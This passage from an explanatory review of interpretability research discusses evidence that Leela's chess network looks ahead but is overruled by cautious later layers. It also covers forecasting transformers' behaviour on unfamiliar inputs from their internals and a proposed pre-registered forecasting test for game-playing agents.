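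They also ran a more direct test on 2,068 puzzles where the model showed signs of look-ahead and ranked the right move first after the second-to-last layer. Cutting the single connection that carries information back from the third move's square made the model stop ranking the right move first in 29.9% of them. Cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same attention head did so in 9.8%. Cutting the single connection along with a similar one in another head did so in 44.4%.

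So look-ahead still operates in these puzzles and matters for many of the answers. The researchers call their figures lower bounds because the information may travel by other paths. They may be right, but the correct move still ranked first after both cuts in more than half of even these selected puzzles, and pattern recognition could have produced that ranking.

### Does caution overrule calculation?

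Sandmann and colleagues blame a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used formulas from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, that score features of a position such as the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. For a feature c, they calculated how much each legal move m would change the score, and averaged over the probabilities that a layer gives those moves:

Δc(layer) = Σₘ p(m) × Δc(m).

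Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 30 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. Each layer's score is the average of these changes, weighted by the probability it gives each move. A layer that gives the sacrifice 60% and the quiet move 40% scores −14, and a layer that gives them 20% and 80% scores +2. Over 10,000 positions from ordinary games, Leela's earlier layers favored attacking moves, and its later layers increasingly favored moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats.

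The researchers then adjusted the activations in the second-to-last layer to make the model give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen the direction and strength of the adjustment on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, where the model solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed but failed 129 it had previously solved.

A simpler explanation for this result is that sacrifices and attacks are usually right in puzzles, so anything that makes the network more aggressive should help, whether or not it releases a solution the network had already found. The separate set gives some support for this. The push recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles there, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that *no* layer had solved. Based on the published totals, the latter account for roughly 240 of the 519 gains. In nearly half of the successes,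 then, the lens detected no earlier answer that the last layer could have overridden.

Several controls address other parts of this worry:

- Fifty random directions, tuned in the same way, helped much less. The effect therefore needs a particular direction.
- The researchers repeatedly chose the best feature, layer and strength on half of the puzzles and tested them on the other half. A safety-related feature won all 200 times, and the solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.3%. The gain isn't a product of trying many settings.
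- Features that separate captures, checks and sacrifices from other moves also tended to work better for steering. Three of the four safety-related features did better than this tendency predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, did only slightly better.
- A push in an early layer worked almost as well. It left the middle layers' preferences nearly unchanged, and about three quarters of the benefit appeared in the last layer.

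The last result is the best evidence for an override, because the effect appears where the right move normally loses to another move. The third control supports the explanation least, even though protecting one's own king is the most obvious form of caution. The steering tests also used only puzzles. Testing the same steering in positions where a quiet move is best would show how often it leads to unsound attacks.

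Leela's training objective doesn't seem to be the problem. The network learns to imitate the results of a search, so the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search went to the right move, so if these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. More likely, it learned to play cautiously, which suits ordinary games, and did the same in these puzzles, where caution is wrong.

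The evidence doesn't establish that the network solved the forgotten puzzles and then discarded the answers. A second output of the same network estimates who will win. In these puzzles, it gave the player an average winning chance of only 21.6%, rising to 75.6% once the right move was on the board. This output is trained to predict how games turn out when an imperfect player continues them, so a low estimate doesn't prove that the network missed the idea. But the estimate would probably have been higher if the network had worked out a forced win.

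### What an unused model is worth

The third question at the start of this reference was whether the output depends on the internal representations. In both networks it does, but that dependence can fail in the situations that matter most. A network can have a world model without keeping track of the current state in it, and can do both without using the model to choose its output. The taxi network has a model but often loses track of the current state. Leela seems to look ahead correctly in many forgotten puzzles, but the result doesn't determine its move.

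A critic could fairly object that only the network's decisions matter, since an accurate internal map does not help a passenger whose route includes a nonexistent street. Vafa and colleagues' practical warning still applies after the reanalysis. Even when its position is supplied from outside, their best network failed on 28% of trips with frequent detours, and it still does not meet their definition of recovering the rules. But we can no longer infer from incoherent routes that the network's map is incoherent.

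The evidence for the map comes from internal tests that a network can fail, not from the driving. The networks trained on shortest routes did fail them. If the evidence came from the driving, the critic would have a serious objection to the new account, because every mistake could be put down to poor use of a good model and no behavior could count against the model.

The right remedy also depends on the diagnosis. A network without a map has to learn one, while the random-walk network probably needs training on long trips. Leela needs only some of the search it normally runs with. Sandmann and colleagues measured how often the full program found the right first move in forgotten puzzles, both with the normal network and with one that takes its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer.

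| Search limit (positions) | Normal network | Last layer skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The zero is by definition, since these are the puzzles the network gets wrong without search. Unlike KataGo's network in the games it lost, Leela's network usually evaluates the position correctly once the right move is played, so a short search is enough to correct its choice.

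## Predicting unfamiliar behavior from internals

The studies of the taxi network and Leela explain mistakes that researchers had already seen. Predicting behavior that nobody has seen yet is a harder test of understanding. In the nine-cell grid example, anyone who reads the two programs can predict how the table and the planner will respond to the new wall, but someone who has only watched them on the open grid can't.

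### Two rules for parentheses

The most thorough attempt to do this with trained networks is Li, Kaufmann and colleagues' (2025) *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses true or false. Two rules fit all the training strings. The counting rule labels a string true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

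| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | True | True | Yes |
| `(()(` | False | False | Yes |
| `())(()` | True | False | No |

Neither rule is a world model, since the strings involve no environment or actions. The study tests whether a network's internals can be used to predict which of several mechanisms it will use on unfamiliar inputs, when all of them produce the same behavior on familiar ones.

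All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 based their answer only on the first symbol, giving "true" if it was an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this heuristic for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the strings whose correct answer is "false". Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

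To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers looked at how its attention heads distributed attention over the string just before the answer. In `())(()`, the third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened, which they call a violation. Some heads consistently separate violations from other symbols by giving every symbol of one kind more attention than any symbol of the other. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds. They predicted that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

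Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most of the unfamiliar strings. The forecast missed 32% of the networks that followed the rule. The 96% overstates how useful the head is for prediction, because two-layer networks tended to learn the nesting rule anyway.

A better measure is AUROC, the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. None of the test networks were used to fit the forecasts, and some had a combination of depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) missing from the fitting data.

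| Basis of the forecast | Familiar training settings | Unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For someone who had already tested networks with the same settings, the settings alone gave a better forecast than either measure of internals. Internals did better when the settings were new, which is also when a forecast is most useful. Internals can still add information when the settings are familiar. Among networks that shared a depth and weight decay but treated unfamiliar strings differently, those with hierarchical heads generally followed the nesting rule more often. Understanding what these heads were doing made the forecast easier to explain, but the general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, gave slightly better forecasts without referring to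 nesting at all.

### A sign that works against the rule it predicts

Li and colleagues then tested whether the attention patterns cause the behavior they predict. They made every head spread its attention evenly over the string and measured how often each network still followed the nesting rule.

The hierarchical heads come in two main types. Violation-detecting heads always give more attention to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string's last symbol is a violation, and otherwise give more attention to the other symbols. Flattening the attention made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less, as expected, but made networks with sign-matching heads follow it more. The result was similar when the researchers flattened one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

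The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicts that a model will follow the nesting rule, even though the heads themselves make this less likely. Similarly, a building with many fire extinguishers probably has a higher fire risk than most, though the extinguishers reduce that risk. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

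This result is limited in an important way because it depends on classifying heads by what they do on *unfamiliar* strings, which a forecaster wouldn't have. A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings switch to favoring violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behavior on familiar strings, flattening the attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The study shows that what predicts a behavior can differ from what causes it, but it shows this less clearly for the heads used to make the forecast.

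Flattening also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). If disabling part of a network barely affects accuracy on familiar inputs, that is weak evidence that the part won't matter on unfamiliar ones.

A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" whether the network moves the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

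In 59 of the networks, an early head concentrated on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. Disabling these heads changed the networks' behavior by less than one percentage point. The forecast based on the heads was also weaker than in the first experiment, with an AUROC of 0.76. The published figures imply that 53 of the 79 networks mostly followed the main-auxiliary rule and that the forecast was correct for 57 networks. Predicting that rule for every network would have been correct for 53.

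### Predicting whether an answer is right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of a language model's answers would be correct after a change to the prompt that left the task the same. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

One of their five tasks gives the model a sentence such as "Anna and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a book to" and asks for the name that isn't repeated. Earlier research had found that language models solve this by working out whether the answer is the first or second name listed. Huang and colleagues' main method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses that mechanism as follows:

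1. Using patching on familiar prompts, the researchers find the part of the activations that carries the answer's position.
2. They run the model on an unfamiliar prompt and note its answer. If it gives the first name listed, the position should be "first".
3. They copy that part of the activations into runs on familiar prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. If those runs now also give the first name listed, the model probably worked out the position in the usual way, so the method predicts that its answer is right.

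The other method, *value probing*, needs no copying. It applies a linear probe to the activations at the position and predicts that the model will answer correctly if the probe is confident about either value.

The researchers compared these methods with two standard ones. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other trains a probe on the last word or symbol of the prompt to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table gives AUROC scores for six of the ten altered settings. For the model's own confidence, it gives the best score among four versions in each setting.

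| Task and change | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated name, with Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Is a price within a range? New currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| A city's country, with different examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, with a distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
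| Hiding knowledge of Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Hiding knowledge of Harry Potter, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings, with a reported average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. The ordinary probe beat it on familiar prompts in three of the five tasks, so its main advantage is that its performance drops less when prompts change. In the city task, the model's accuracy was 89% under the mildest change to the prompt's examples and 72% under the worst. The best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739 between those cases, while counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

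The near-perfect score for names may be somewhat inflated. The paper allows the expected position to come from the prompt instead of the model's answer, which amounts to knowing the right answer in advance. The method also requires researchers to know at least part of the mechanism. For multiple-choice questions, they knew only how the model selects an option, not how it solves a problem in law or algebra, and the advantage was small.

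More importantly, this method is closer to error detection than to forecasting, because it needs the unfamiliar prompt and usually the model's answer to it. It could help someone decide whether to trust an answer, but it wouldn't tell a developer beforehand which kinds of prompt will cause errors. Li and colleagues' forecasts, by contrast, use only familiar inputs.

The two studies also seem to disagree about whether a useful predictor has to be a cause, but they made different comparisons. Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role predicted correctness best after a change, while Li and colleagues found useful predictors that had no such role or worked against the behavior. A side effect of learning a rule can be a good sign of that rule across many networks trained in similar ways. Within one network, a feature that doesn't help produce the answer is less likely to keep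 tracking whether the answer is right. A causal role doesn't guarantee good prediction either, since Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer features strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. This is probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

In 2026, several papers argued that such forecasts should become a standard test of interpretability research. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Suppose a neuron in a translation model makes the Spanish word for "doctor" masculine, and every doctor in the training data is a man. The neuron could represent doctors or men, and only unfamiliar sentences can show which. *Position* (2026), on studying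 how networks change during training, likewise recommends tests that preserve the proposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, by argument rather than measurement, and conclude that none meets all three standards. They rate attention patterns as not predictive, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) comes closer to a usable method. It proposes a score that ranks models by how well they should handle unfamiliar data, using only the circuits (connected parts of a model that carry out a task) found on familiar data.

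*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition based on difficult mathematics problems. Each entry receives a problem, a language model that solves it, and a type of change, such as renaming variables or adding typos, and must predict whether the model will still solve most of the altered versions. The organizers plan to use 180 problems and at least eight models, and to keep 30 of the problems private for the final test.

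So far, the organizers have found that small changes to a problem's text can lower a model's accuracy. On one problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and on another, typing errors cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such drops are. The organizers also tested two simple methods of predicting robustness, using one model with eight billion parameters. A probe of the model's activations reached up to 58% accuracy, and a classifier based on its confidence while reasoning reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's margin over guessing was about as large as its reported uncertainty of 7.5 points.

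The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists a final deadline of October 25, 2026, and a workshop on December 11. The organizers don't seem to have published results yet. A high winning score might be only weak evidence that examining a model's internals helps, because entries may use any statistic about the model, including ones based on its outputs alone. It would be good evidence only if the winning entry used internals and clearly beat the best entry that didn't.

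### The missing test for agents

No published study of a game-playing or navigation agent seems to have registered predictions based on the agent's internals before testing it in unfamiliar situations, and compared them with predictions based on behavior alone.

Some studies have come close to predicting unfamiliar behavior from internals. In a case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent learned to reach a goal that was always in the top right corner of a grid, with lava always in the same place. Its policy was a readable decision tree, which showed that the agent had not learned to seek the goal in general. The agent then got stuck in tests where the goal and lava had been moved, which confirmed this. But anyone who knew that the goal never moved in training might have predicted this without reading the tree.

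The taxi networks raise a similar problem. Those with better internal maps handled detours better, but Beckmann and colleagues already knew how most of them had performed. They could also have made much the same forecast from the kind of route used in training. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues made a network solve larger levels by using their account of how plans grow. Their prediction succeeded, but it was about the effect of changing the weights, not about how the unchanged network would behave.

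Forecasts from behavior can also be hard to improve on. In the mazes Brown and Young studied, a single score for each object predicted almost 90% of an agent's choices between unfamiliar pairs. A forecast from internals would need to be more accurate than that to justify the extra work.

Registering predictions in advance is practical, since language model researchers already do it. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) publicly recorded its predictions before the relevant data existed or before anyone had read that data. One group of predictions was about unfamiliar inputs, and the paper reported a prediction that failed. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) fixed six predictions and a pass mark for each before its final tests, although these were about the effects of interventions.

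One team could study the internals of many trained agents while another received only the agents' training settings and recordings of them playing familiar levels. Before any tests were run, both teams would state the probability that each agent will succeed in each altered level, such as one with a new wall or a moved goal. The Brier score would suit this comparison. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A 90% forecast receives a penalty of 0.01 if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* uses this score for forecasts of whether AI systems answer questions correctly.

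The most informative agents would have the same training settings and play almost identically on familiar levels, but differently on the altered ones. The behavior team would then have little evidence for telling the agents apart, so any clear advantage for the other team would have to come from the internals.
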